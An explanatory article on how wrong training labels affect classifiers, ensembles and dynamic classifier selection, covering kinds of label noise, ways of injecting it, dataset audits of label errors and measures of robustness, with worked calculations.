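# Classifier ensembles and dynamic selection when some training labels are wrong

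## Wrong labels, ensembles and choosing a classifier for each input

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message, or "normal" or "abnormal" for a spot on a mammogram. It learns from examples, each of which pairs measurements (features) with a recorded class (the label). Label noise means wrong labels among those examples, whatever their cause, and the corruption rate, ρ, is the fraction of labels that are wrong. An ensemble is a group of classifiers that together give one answer. Ensembles have a reputation for tolerating label noise. Dynamic selection, which chooses which members of the ensemble to trust for each input, has a reputation for beating ordinary ensembles, but mostly on data without added label noise.

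Anyone who builds a classifier divides the labelled examples into three parts. The classifier learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare finished classifiers and adjust their options. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate accuracy, which is the share of new inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, used 70 per cent of each dataset for training, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for testing.

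Wrong labels in the training set produce worse classifiers, and wrong labels in the validation set lead to worse choices between classifiers. Wrong labels in the test set make the measured accuracy wrong. For example, a perfect classifier scores only 90 per cent if a tenth of the test labels are wrong. Lassance and De Bock corrupted only the training and validation labels, which avoids this last problem.

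### How labels come to be wrong

Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list four sources of wrong labels. The recorded information may be too poor to settle the class. Experts make mistakes. Some judgements are subjective, so two specialists marking the same electrocardiogram put the boundaries in slightly different places. Errors also occur in transmission and data entry, and Frénay and Kabán cite estimates that encoding errors alone come to around 5 per cent in real databases. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite reported rates between 8.0 and 38.5 per cent for real datasets. These figures are rough. As Frénay and Kabán point out, few real datasets have had their mislabelled examples identified, so most experiments start from labels presumed correct and flip some of them on purpose, and the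 results depend on which labels the experimenter flips.

Symmetric noise is the simplest choice, in which every example is equally likely to be mislabelled and each wrong class is equally likely. With c classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − ρ and changes to each wrong class with probability ρ/(c − 1).

Under class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the true class. In Song and colleagues' example, a dog is more likely to be labelled "cat" than "fish". A table of flip probabilities, one for each pair of true and recorded classes, describes this kind of noise completely.

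With input-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on an example's features as well as its true class, so it can differ between two examples of the same class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, a 2026 paper, writes this as P(ỹ | x, y), the probability of the recorded label ỹ given the input x and the true class y. Boundary noise, which mainly affects examples near the border between classes, is the kind that matters most for dynamic selection. Drawing on an earlier benchmark study, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) argue in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* that errors in tabular data (data in rows and columns) often occur near these borders or in sparsely populated regions. In either place, a wrong label is hard to tell from a difficult example. Their claim is plausible, since annotators hesitate most over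 ambiguous cases, but Frénay and Kabán thought it unclear in 2014 which kind of noise was the most realistic.

In adversarial label noise, somebody who wants the classifier to fail picks the labels to change, and no fixed probability describes the choice. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) notes that researchers had studied these attacks far less than attacks on the inputs of a trained network.

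The table shows how much the kinds can differ at the same corruption rate, ρ = 0.10. It assumes two classes, A and B, of equal size. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Kind of noise | Chance that a true A carries label B | Chance that a true B carries label A |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Class-dependent | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Input-dependent: the fifth of examples nearest the border | 0.40 | 0.40 |
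| Input-dependent: all other examples | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Adversarial | the attacker picks any tenth of the examples | the attacker picks any tenth of the examples |

A little algebra shows why the kind matters as well as the amount. Let p be the true probability that an input belongs to class A, and let a and b be the flip probabilities from A to B and from B to A. The probability that the recorded label is A is then

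(1 − a)p + b(1 − p).

Under symmetric noise, a and b both equal ρ, and the expression becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p. For any ρ below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when p does, so a learner with unlimited data would draw the same border as from clean labels. With the class-dependent noise rates in the table, the expression is 0.02 + 0.80p, which exceeds one half only when p is above 0.60. The learner would therefore give the wrong answer for every input with p between 0.50 and 0.60, even with unlimited data.

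Symmetric noise also hurts real learners, because they have limited data and can fit individual wrong labels. The factor 1 − 2ρ roughly measures how much of the signal remains. It is 0.8 in the symmetric row, but in the input-dependent row it is only 0.2 near the border, where good evidence matters most.

### From one classifier to a pool

An ensemble combines several classifiers, called its base classifiers. The pool is the set of all trained base classifiers available to combine or select. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose three classifiers each mislabel two of ten messages. If no two of them err on the same message, every message gets at least two correct votes, and the majority labels all ten correctly. If all three err on the same two messages, the majority errs there too and scores 80 per cent, the same as each classifier alone. Voting therefore improves accuracy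 only when the classifiers err on different messages. Wrong labels can reduce this gain, because classifiers trained on the same mislabelled examples can learn the same mistakes.

Most methods for building a pool are ways of making its members differ.

Bagging draws many random samples from the training set, with replacement, so an example may appear several times in one sample and not at all in another. It trains one base classifier on each sample and combines the classifiers' predictions by voting.

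Boosting trains base classifiers one after another, and each new one gives more weight to the examples its predecessors got wrong. The final answer combines the outputs of all the classifiers, usually with weights.

A random forest is bagging applied to decision trees, classifiers that reach a label through a series of simple questions about the features. Each question can use only a random subset of the features, which makes the trees differ even more.

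Wrong labels affect bagging and boosting quite differently, because an example that boosting repeatedly misclassifies may simply have a wrong label.

There are three ways to use the pool. A static vote takes a majority vote of the whole pool for every input. The single best method uses only the base classifier with the highest validation accuracy for every input.

Dynamic selection chooses one or more base classifiers for each input. It judges them on a set of labelled examples called the selection set (DSEL), which can come from the training or validation data. For a new input, most methods find the nearest examples in the selection set, and this neighbourhood is called the region of competence. Cruz, Zakane and colleagues (2017) used seven neighbours in *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*. The method estimates each base classifier's competence, meaning its ability to label this input correctly,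 from its results in that region. The most competent classifier or classifiers then label the input.

Choosing the single best classifier also depends on validation labels, but it averages over the whole validation set, which has hundreds of labels or more, while a neighbour-based method may rely on seven labels for each input.

### Where dynamic selection came from

The idea developed in the 1990s, partly through work on breast cancer screening. Woods (1995), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis and Automated Screening of Digital Mammograms*, trained six classifiers to mark each pixel of a mammogram as normal or abnormal. The study split 40 images into two sets and used each in turn for training and testing. No classifier was best at every detection rate. In the first of the two runs, one decision tree gave the fewest false alarms when the system had to detect less than about 79 per cent of the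 abnormal pixels, a second kind of tree did best between about 79 and 92 per cent, and a nearest-neighbour classifier did best over most of the range above that.

If the best classifier changes with the working conditions, it may also change from one part of the data to another. Woods's method found the training examples nearest to a new pixel, estimated each classifier's accuracy on them and used the most accurate classifier's answer. When the method was set to catch more than 80 per cent of the abnormal pixels, its false alarm rate was 0.5 to 2 percentage points below that of the best individual classifier. An image has two or three million pixels, so Woods estimated that the method wrongly flagged 10,000 to 60,000 fewer pixels per image.

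The comparison was demanding, because Woods had tuned the individual classifiers and set the method against a composite of their best results. However, Woods chose a neighbourhood size of ten after comparing several sizes on the test images, and the report gives no figures to support its statement that simple voting brought no significant improvement. This early evidence therefore favours selection over the best single classifier, but it is little evidence on whether selection beats voting. Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, then tested the approach on five real datasets. *Integrating multiple classifiers by finding their areas of expertise* proposes a similar method, which uses training examples to learn where each classifier is reliable.

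The usual reason to expect selection to beat a vote, given in *DESlib* (2018), the paper on a software library for these methods, is that each base classifier is an expert in a different region of the data. A static vote counts every member equally everywhere. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an input close to a class border and four base classifiers. Two label the input correctly and two do not, so a majority vote would tie. One of the two correct classifiers also labels all seven neighbours correctly, so selection by local accuracy picks it and gets the input right, even though most of the neighbours belong to the other class.

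*Dynamic Classifier Selection*, a set of tutorial slides by Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, describes two classifiers that are each right only half the time, but at least one of them is right on every input. An "oracle", an imaginary selector that always picks a correct classifier if the pool contains one, would therefore score 100 per cent. A perfect oracle score is easy to get, though. In a two-class problem, a classifier that always answers A and another that always answers B also achieve it together, even though neither uses the input. A high oracle score therefore doesn't show whether a real selector, which has to rely on recorded labels, can find the right classifier.

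The same slides report accuracies on an artificial two-class problem with a complicated border. Selection among five linear classifiers, which can each draw only a straight border, reached between 94.2 and 96.1 per cent, against 92.8 for a random forest and 70.1 for AdaBoost, a standard form of boosting. That is impressive for so small a pool, but the problem is close to the best case for trusting the neighbours, because the classes do not overlap and the labels are correct. All methods also ran on default settings.

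### What "preserves accuracy" can mean

Walmsley (2020), in *An Investigation into the Effects of Label Noise on Dynamic Selection Algorithms*, cites earlier findings that dynamic selection outperforms both single classifiers and votes of the whole pool, but notes that the methods depend heavily on the quality of the selection set. If labels in that set are wrong, a good classifier can be judged incompetent for giving the right answer.

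The question, then, is whether dynamic selection preserves accuracy when between 5 and 20 per cent of the labels used for training and selection are wrong. Write A(0) for a method's accuracy on correctly labelled test data after learning from clean labels, and A(ρ) for its accuracy after learning from corrupted ones. The loss is A(0) − A(ρ). "Preserves accuracy" can mean that dynamic selection loses less than

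- a single classifier that the builder fixed in advance,
- the single best, which the builder picks on the (corrupted) validation data, or
- a static vote of the same pool.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Lassance and De Bock's results on a dataset called texture illustrate this. Their pool contained a random forest, a gradient boosting model and XGBoost (another boosting program). Each is itself an ensemble of trees but counts as one base classifier in the pool. With 5 per cent of the training and validation labels corrupted, the random forest fell from 97.5 to 87.3 per cent. KNORA-U, a neighbour-based selection method, fell only from 98.2 to 97.7 per cent, so it looks very robust next to the random forest.

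The single best, however, lost nothing, going from 98.0 to 98.1 per cent. Its average on the corrupted data equals XGBoost's to the last digit reported, which suggests that XGBoost scored best even on the corrupted validation labels in all fifteen random splits. KNORA-U began slightly ahead of the single best and finished slightly behind it. Texture is an extreme case, and on most of the study's fifteen datasets the same corruption changed the scores of all these methods by less than two points. The third comparison can't be made in this study because Lassance and De Bock did not include a plain majority vote of the three models.

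## Deciding how much label noise to test, and where to put it

A method's loss, A(0) − A(ρ), depends on how many labels the experimenter corrupts, which ones, and in which part of the data. Two studies can both report "20 per cent label noise" even though one corrupted twice as many labels as the other.

### How many labels are wrong in practice

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated label error rates for ten popular image, text and audio datasets. They flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its recorded label. The rates ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12 per cent for QuickDraw (quick sketches) and averaged at least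 3.3 per cent.

These are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts who checked a sample of unflagged images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, found problems with 16 per cent of them. Counting these would raise ImageNet's error rate from about 6 per cent to nearly 20. However, more than half of the problem images contained two classes, and only 3.2 per cent of the unflagged images clearly belonged to a different class.

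In two audits from 2026, people checked every label, with no flagging step first. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12 per cent of the labels in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set were wrong. By their counts, this includes the 3.8 per cent of images with no object from any ImageNet class. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, describe a two-year check of 400,000 scanned pages in the standard dataset for sorting documents by type. They put the error rate at 10.5 per cent, but about half of the faulty pages fitted none of the sixteen classes.

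The last column of the table is calculated from the audits' counts. It excludes examples that fit no class, examples that fit both the recorded class and another, and examples on which the annotators disagreed.

| Dataset | Audit | Any label error (%) | A different class is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.2 |
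| IMDB (film reviews) | Northcutt and colleagues | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, flagged images only | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| QuickDraw | Northcutt and colleagues | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, every image | Volkov and colleagues | 12 | 8.3 |
| RVL-CDIP | Larson and Leach | 10.5 | 3.8 |

The last column is the one to compare with an injection experiment, because injection replaces a correct class with another class and cannot imitate a page that fits no class. An injected rate of 5 per cent is therefore ordinary for a large dataset, and 10 per cent is slightly above the worst in the table. A rate of 20 per cent would be high for a curated benchmark, but it is within the range that Song and colleagues cite for real datasets.

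Some classes can also have much more label noise than the average. In RVL-CDIP, the label error rate was 1.5 per cent for résumés and 31.3 per cent for letters, and 84 per cent of the relabelled letters were really memos.

None of these datasets is tabular, so a builder with tabular data should measure the rate by having someone relabel a random sample. If about a tenth of the labels are wrong, 400 examples are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly three percentage points. Larson and Leach estimated 8.1 per cent from a sample of 16,000 training pages, and a later check of all the training pages, using the same definition, gave 9.0 per cent.

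The sample has to be random, because hard examples are mislabeled more often. ImageNet-Hard is a test collection of images that classifiers tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 5,464 of its images with the new ImageNet annotations and found that 32 per cent had no correct label. Anyone claiming that dynamic selection helps most on difficult inputs needs to check those inputs' labels first.

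### Symmetric flips, and a version that flips fewer labels

To inject symmetric noise at rate ρ into N labels with K classes, an experimenter

1. sets the test set aside and leaves its labels alone,
2. picks ρN of the other labels at random,
3. replaces each with one of the K − 1 other classes, all equally likely, and
4. keeps a list of the changed labels.

In *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015) changed exactly the stated percentage of labels this way. Some experimenters instead give each label an independent chance ρ of changing. With 1,000 labels and ρ = 0.05, the number of wrong labels varies between about 36 and 64 from run to run.

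A different procedure picks the same ρN labels but replaces each with a class drawn from all K, so the true class can come back. It does so with probability 1/K, and the effective corruption rate is only

ρ(1 − 1/K).

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same formula. With 100 classes, the nominal and actual noise rates are almost equal. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026), which is about selecting training examples, not classifiers, describes 20 per cent noise made this way on CIFAR-100, where the expected share of wrong labels is 19.8 per cent. With two classes, a nominal rate of 20 per cent makes only 10 per cent of the labels wrong on average.

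Both versions are called "symmetric noise". *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) distinguishes them as "symm-inc", which includes the true class among the replacements, and "symm-exc", which excludes it. If a two-class study reports a rate of 20 per cent without saying which version it used, that could mean either 10 or 20 per cent of the labels are wrong.

Symmetric noise is also an easy test when there are many classes. At ρ = 0.20 with 100 classes, each wrong class receives only about 0.2 per cent of a true class's labels, so the correct label is still by far the most common. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that, for an ideal classifier on 1,000 classes, accuracy on clean test labels would collapse only when the noise exceeded 99.9 per cent.

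Class-dependent noise is harder because it concentrates the errors in a few wrong classes. The simplest method in *AQuA* (2023), a benchmark of label quality, changes each chosen label to the next class in the list. With two classes, this is the same as a symmetric flip.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses a more realistic method. It trains a classifier, builds a table T of how often the classifier mistakes each class for another, and changes class a to class b with a probability proportional to exp(T_ab). If the entries of T are scaled to proportions between 0 and 1, no wrong class can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, and the noise stays close to symmetric.

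### Noise near the class border

Ali and colleagues give a short procedure for boundary noise, which they call fringe-based noise. It relies on logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a straight border and gives each class a probability. The experimenter

1. rescales the features to a common range,
2. fits a logistic regression to the data with their original labels,
3. notes the probability it gives to each example's recorded label,
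4. takes the ρN examples with the lowest of these probabilities, and
5. changes each of their labels to a random other class.

Ali and colleagues used noise rates of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. The corrupted sets are nested, so a label flipped at one rate is also flipped at every higher rate, which makes the rates easier to compare. An experimenter can also nest the sets with symmetric noise by shuffling the examples once and always flipping labels from the top of the list.

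The procedure starts with the examples whose recorded labels have the lowest probability, not with those closest to the border. Suppose four examples in a two-class task have probabilities of 0.03, 0.20, 0.49 and 0.90 for their recorded labels. Flipping half of the labels changes the first two, while the example at 0.49 keeps its label even though it is almost exactly on the border.

When the logistic regression gives an example's original label a probability below 0.5, it misclassifies the example. In a two-class task, flipping that label makes it match the prediction. If the logistic regression gets 15 per cent of the examples wrong, every flip at ρ = 0.05 or 0.10 brings a label into agreement with its prediction. A straight border therefore fits the corrupted data better than the clean data. A base classifier that has learned the true, more complicated border now disagrees with the flipped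 labels on examples it classifies correctly.

That is a severe test for dynamic selection, which is supposed to find such specialists, but it is a less convincing imitation of annotators who hesitate over close cases. An experimenter could imitate them by flipping the labels of the examples with the smallest gap between their two highest class probabilities. Ali and colleagues consider their noise more realistic than uniform flips, but note that it may not capture the complexity of real labelling errors.

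Ali and colleagues built the procedure to compare programs that detect wrong labels, so they could corrupt a whole dataset. An experimenter who uses it to test classifiers needs a clean test set, and should set that aside before fitting the logistic regression. The procedure picks the examples to corrupt without randomness, and with two classes the replacement label isn't random either. Repeating the corruption on the same data gives the same result, so repeated runs need new splits.

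Image researchers can avoid some of these choices by using datasets such as CIFAR-10N, which keeps human annotators' mistakes. For tabular data, testing with both symmetric and boundary noise is sensible because a method may work well under one and fail under the other.

### Rare classes

Flipping the same percentage of labels in each class does more damage to a rare class. In a set of 90 majority and 10 minority examples, flipping 10 per cent of each class gives nine majority examples the minority label and one minority example the majority label.

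| Recorded label | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 81 | 1 | 82 | 1.2% |
| Minority | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

Half of the minority labels are wrong although the corruption rate is only 10 per cent. The minority class also appears to be almost twice its real size. In general, if the minority class makes up a share m of the data, the share of wrong labels among those recorded as minority is

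ρ(1 − m) / [ρ(1 − m) + (1 − ρ)m].

With m = 0.10, this comes to 32 per cent at ρ = 0.05 and 69 per cent at ρ = 0.20. Keeping the class sizes fixed does not help. If there are ten minority examples and the experimenter flips five labels in each direction, ten examples still carry the minority label, but five of them are mislabelled.

*When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024), on finding defects in sewer images, describes the same effect. Positive labels are scarce in such data, so uniform flipping mostly turns negatives into positives.

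A study on imbalanced data should therefore report the share of wrong labels within each recorded class. It should also report more than overall accuracy. In the example, a classifier that always predicts the majority class scores 90 per cent on clean test labels regardless of the training data, so it appears perfectly robust.

### Which part of the data to corrupt

Dynamic selection uses labels twice, first to train the base classifiers and then to evaluate them. Corrupting the labels for each use separately shows how much each contributes to a drop in performance.

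| Training labels | Selection labels | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Clean | Damage to the base classifiers |
| Clean | Corrupted | Damage to the choice among them |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | What a builder without any trusted labels should expect |

The middle row shows how label noise harms selection alone. Corrupting only the selection set leaves the pool unchanged, so a static vote gives the same answers as before, and any accuracy that dynamic selection loses is due to the selection step. This effect can't be isolated if the training data also serve as the selection set, because every wrong label then harms both the pool and the selection.

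Many experiments cover only the first row. Sáez and colleagues corrupted only the training data, as did the CIFAR-100 experiment described above. These results are fair evidence about a classifier or a static vote, but they don't show that dynamic selection still works when the selection set also contains wrong labels.

Splitting one collection into three parts usually leaves similar errors in all of them. In RVL-CDIP, the errors came from unclear borders between classes, and Larson and Leach found that they recur in the same direction in the training, validation and test sets. The bottom row is therefore the realistic one for training and selection labels, but the test labels need separate treatment.

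### What wrong test labels do to the score

A classifier agrees with a test label when both are right or, in a two-class task, when both are wrong. If its true accuracy is a and the experimenter flips a fraction t of the test labels at random, the expected measured accuracy is

a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t.

For a = 0.95 and t = 0.05, the measured accuracy is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. A classifier that scored 95 per cent on clean test labels would therefore appear to have lost 4.5 points, even if it had not changed.

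Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls error measured against possibly faulty labels the "disagreement rate", to distinguish it from the true error. Random flips at a rate t below one half preserve the expected order of classifiers but shrink the gaps between them. At a flip rate of 5 per cent, for example, classifiers with true accuracies of 95 and 93 per cent have expected measured accuracies of 90.5 and 88.7 per cent, so the gap falls from 2 points to 1.8. When t is known, the true accuracy can be estimated as (measured accuracy − t)/(1 − 2t).

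This correction fails if the classifier has learned the same mistakes that are in the test labels. The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8 per cent, but 3.8 per cent of the pages belong in a different class from their label. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, a perfect classifier would score at most 96.2 per cent. In that case, the leading model must be reproducing the wrong label on at least 2.6 per cent of the test pages, and those answers are scored as correct.

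A model that learns label mistakes in training can also gain an advantage over other kinds of model when the test labels share those mistakes. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the old and the new ImageNet labels, leaving out images with no valid class. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 0.05 points higher on the new labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 5.1 points higher, which narrowed its gap with EVA-02 from 18.8 points to 13.7. Part of that gain comes from more lenient scoring, because the new labels accept any of several classes when an image shows several objects.

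Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the test labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged but nearly reversed their ranking on the images whose labels were corrected. On those images, the model ranked first under the old labels fell to 29th, and the one ranked last, a small network called ResNet-18, rose to first. The correction method may have caused some of this reversal, because it relied on predictions from a related network, ResNet-50. The finding is still a good reason not to use uncorrected test labels to choose between methods when label errors are common.

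### Measuring the loss

The plain loss in percentage points is easy to read, but it can reward a bad classifier. A coin-flipper on two equal classes scores 50 per cent at every corruption rate and never loses anything. The relative loss of accuracy,

RLA = (A(0) − A(ρ)) / A(0),

has the same weakness. Sáez and colleagues proposed the equalized loss of accuracy to correct it. With accuracies in per cent,

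ELA = (100 − A(ρ)) / A(0).

Lower values of both RLA and ELA are better. ELA equals RLA plus (100 − A(0))/A(0), a term that grows as accuracy on clean data falls. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (Miranda, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) compares a method whose accuracy stays at 50 per cent as noise increases with one whose accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent. RLA is 0 for the first method and 0.0625 for the second, so it ranks the useless method higher. ELA is 1.0 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so it ranks the more accurate method higher.

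The choice of measure also changes conclusions on real data. Sáez and colleagues compared the C4.5 decision tree with a support vector machine (SVM), which places its border using the training examples nearest to it, on 32 datasets with 10 per cent of the training labels flipped. Average accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.4 per cent for C4.5 and from 82.2 to 78.5 per cent for the SVM. C4.5 had the better RLA on 23 datasets, but each method had the better ELA on 16.

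One of those datasets, vowel, shows why RLA and ELA disagree. C4.5's accuracy fell from 78.6 to 74.9 per cent, and the SVM's from 99.3 to 87.1. C4.5 scores better on RLA because it lost less accuracy, while the SVM scores better on ELA because it was still 12 points more accurate after the corruption. The SVM is the better choice for a builder who has to work with noisy labels.

ELA also has a flaw. If one method's accuracy falls from 100 to 80 per cent and another's stays at 80, their ELA values are 0.20 and 0.25. The method that lost 20 points gets the better (lower) score, although both now make the same number of errors. No single figure can replace A(0) and A(ρ), and a reader who has both can calculate any of these measures.

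### What a trustworthy test reports

A claim that a method is robust to label noise should come with

- the rate, as the share of labels that actually changed, both overall and within each recorded class;
- the type of noise, including whether the true class could return and, for boundary noise, how the experimenter ranked the examples;
- the corrupted splits, and whether the selection set shares examples with the training set;
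- clean test labels, or at least a hand-checked random sample of them;
- repeated runs with fresh splits and fresh corruption, the spread of the results, and the same corrupted labels for every method, since a selection set of 200 examples at 5 per cent corruption holds only ten wrong labels and a single run depends heavily on which ten;
- A(0), A(ρ) and the loss for every method, including the single best and a static vote of the same pool.

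## Measuring what wrong labels cost a single classifier

With two classes and symmetric noise at a rate below one half, wrong labels need not reduce a classifier's accuracy, because the best decision for every input is the same as with clean labels. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) prove in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that the best decisions also stay the same when the flip rate varies from input to input, as long as the rate at each input is below one half and the same for both classes.

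Label noise shrinks the margin. If an input's true probability p of belonging to class A is 0.60, its recorded label is A with probability 0.58 at ρ = 0.10 and 0.56 at ρ = 0.20, and it takes more examples to distinguish 0.56 from one half than to distinguish 0.60 from one half. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so it is 1.2 times the noise-free number at ρ = 0.05, 1.6 times at 0.10 and 2.8 times at 0.20. A classifier flexible enough to fit each wrong label is harmed much more than this.

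### One neighbour or seven

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) gives an input the majority label of the k closest training examples. With k = 1, it copies the nearest example's label even when that label is wrong. In a pure region, where all the examples truly belong to one class, its error rate is therefore ρ, the fraction of labels that are wrong.

With k = 7, at least four of the seven labels must be wrong to outvote the rest. If errors are independent, the probability is

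Σ C(7, j) ρ^j (1 − ρ)^(7−j), for j from 4 to 7.

This comes to about 0.0002 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.003 at ρ = 0.10. Near a class border, some neighbours truly belong to the other class, so fewer wrong labels are enough to change the result. Every entry in this table would be zero with clean labels.

| Neighbours | Truly of the input's class | Wrong answer, ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
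| 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 19% |
| 7 | 4 | 16% | 26% | 37% |

Using seven neighbours thus gives almost complete protection against wrong labels in the interior of a class, but rather little at its edge. The protection also depends on the labelling errors being independent. If one annotator mislabelled a whole batch of similar examples, all seven neighbours may be wrong.

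Cannings and colleagues also work out how wrong labels affect k-NN's excess error, meaning its error above that of the best possible rule, in large samples. With d features and a well-chosen k, symmetric noise multiplies the excess error by (1 − 2ρ)^(−8/(d+4)), under conditions that include d being at least five. For five features, the factor is 1.10 at ρ = 0.05, 1.22 at 0.10 and 1.57 at 0.20. If the best rule has an error of 7 per cent and k-NN has 8 per cent with clean labels, then 10 per cent noise raises k-NN's error only to about 8.2 per cent.

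### How a decision tree breaks up

A decision tree program usually picks the split that most reduces the Gini impurity, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of one class in a group of examples. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, show that symmetric noise, which flips each label with probability ρ, multiplies the gain from every possible split by the same factor, (1 − 2ρ)². The best split therefore doesn't change, so with enough data at each step the program makes the same choices as it would with correct labels.

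Wrong labels cause trouble lower in the tree if the program keeps splitting until every leaf (final group) contains only one recorded class. If 1,000 examples are spread evenly along one feature, with class A on the left and class B on the right, a tree grown on clean labels has two leaves. An isolated wrong label gets its own leaf and splits the group around it in two. The calculated averages are as follows.

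| ρ | Leaves | Accuracy on the training labels | Accuracy on equally noisy validation labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 97 | 100% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 181 | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 321 | 100% | 68% | 80% |

The fully grown tree behaves like a single nearest neighbour here and loses the full ρ in accuracy. At ρ = 0.20, its leaves hold three examples on average. With many features it loses more, because the later splits are chosen from these small groups of examples.

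Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of leaf size on an artificial checkerboard with 20,000 training examples. Trees with very small leaves were not robust even with that much data, while a minimum of 50 examples per leaf seemed to be enough at 30 per cent noise. That is far more than the seven in the nearest-neighbour calculation, which assumes that labels don't affect which examples vote together. A tree-growing program uses the labels to form the leaves, so it can put several wrong ones in the same leaf.

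### Why a linear model moves its border

Wrong labels can shift a linear model's entire decision boundary, even though the model can't fit a small, separate region around a single wrong label.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, and draws a straight border between the clouds. Cannings and colleagues prove that symmetric noise leaves the border pointing in the same direction but generally shifts it, unless the two classes are equally common. More data doesn't correct the shift. The noise doesn't change the best possible rule, but LDA no longer finds it, because each recorded class now mixes points from both clouds.

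Their formula gives the size of the shift. In one of their examples, 90 per cent of the inputs belong to a class centred at −1 and 10 per cent to a class centred at +1, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what LDA would do with unlimited training data.

| ρ | Position of the border | Total error | Rare-class inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 7.0% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 1.23 | 7.1% | 59% |
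| 0.10 | 1.41 | 7.3% | 66% |
| 0.20 | 1.76 | 8.0% | 78% |

The mislabelled examples make the two classes look more alike, so the model relies less on the features and more on one class being larger. Anyone who tracked only total error would miss most of the harm, because total error hardly changes.

Ghosh and colleagues saw an extreme version with a linear SVM. They used 40,000 examples, again split 90 to 10, which a straight line could separate perfectly. The SVM's accuracy fell from 99.9 per cent to 96.7 per cent at 10 per cent noise and to 90.0 per cent at 20 per cent noise, the same as always predicting the larger class. A decision tree with at least 250 examples per leaf stayed at almost exactly 100 per cent.

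*TabPFN* (2025) repeats the two experimental designs of Cannings and colleagues with a newer classifier, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. Linear discriminant analysis was not robust to wrong labels in the first design and did badly in the second, where the true boundary between the classes is curved. K-nearest neighbours was partly robust, and the pretrained network lost only a little accuracy.

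### When the best rule itself changes

Under class-dependent noise, the best rule can change. With flip rates a from A to B and b from B to A, a learner with unlimited data answers A only when p exceeds

(½ − b)/(1 − a − b).

With a = 0.18 and b = 0.02, the cut-off is 0.60, as in the earlier example. Inputs outside the band between one half and the cut-off are unaffected. This agrees with *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels* (Gao, Yang and Zhou, 2016), which proves that k-NN still classifies most examples correctly under such noise, apart from a few on which the noise completely misleads it.

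A classifier can correct for this when the flip rates are known. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) changes the share of votes that A needs from one half to (1 + b − a)/2, or 0.42 in the example, so three votes out of seven would be enough. Its method estimates a and b from the most one-sided neighbourhoods in the data. This is sensible if each class has some inputs that almost certainly belong to it, but risky if the classes overlap everywhere.

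The kind of label noise can affect a classifier's accuracy even when the amount is fixed. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports results for 2,818 training texts, 548 of them with wrong labels. The wrong labels were either spread evenly over the other classes or always assigned to one easily confused class. A linear classifier based on word frequencies lost 6.9 points of accuracy with the even spread and 10.1 with the easily confused class. A fine-tuned language model lost 3.4 and 7.4 points, though each of its figures comes from a single run.

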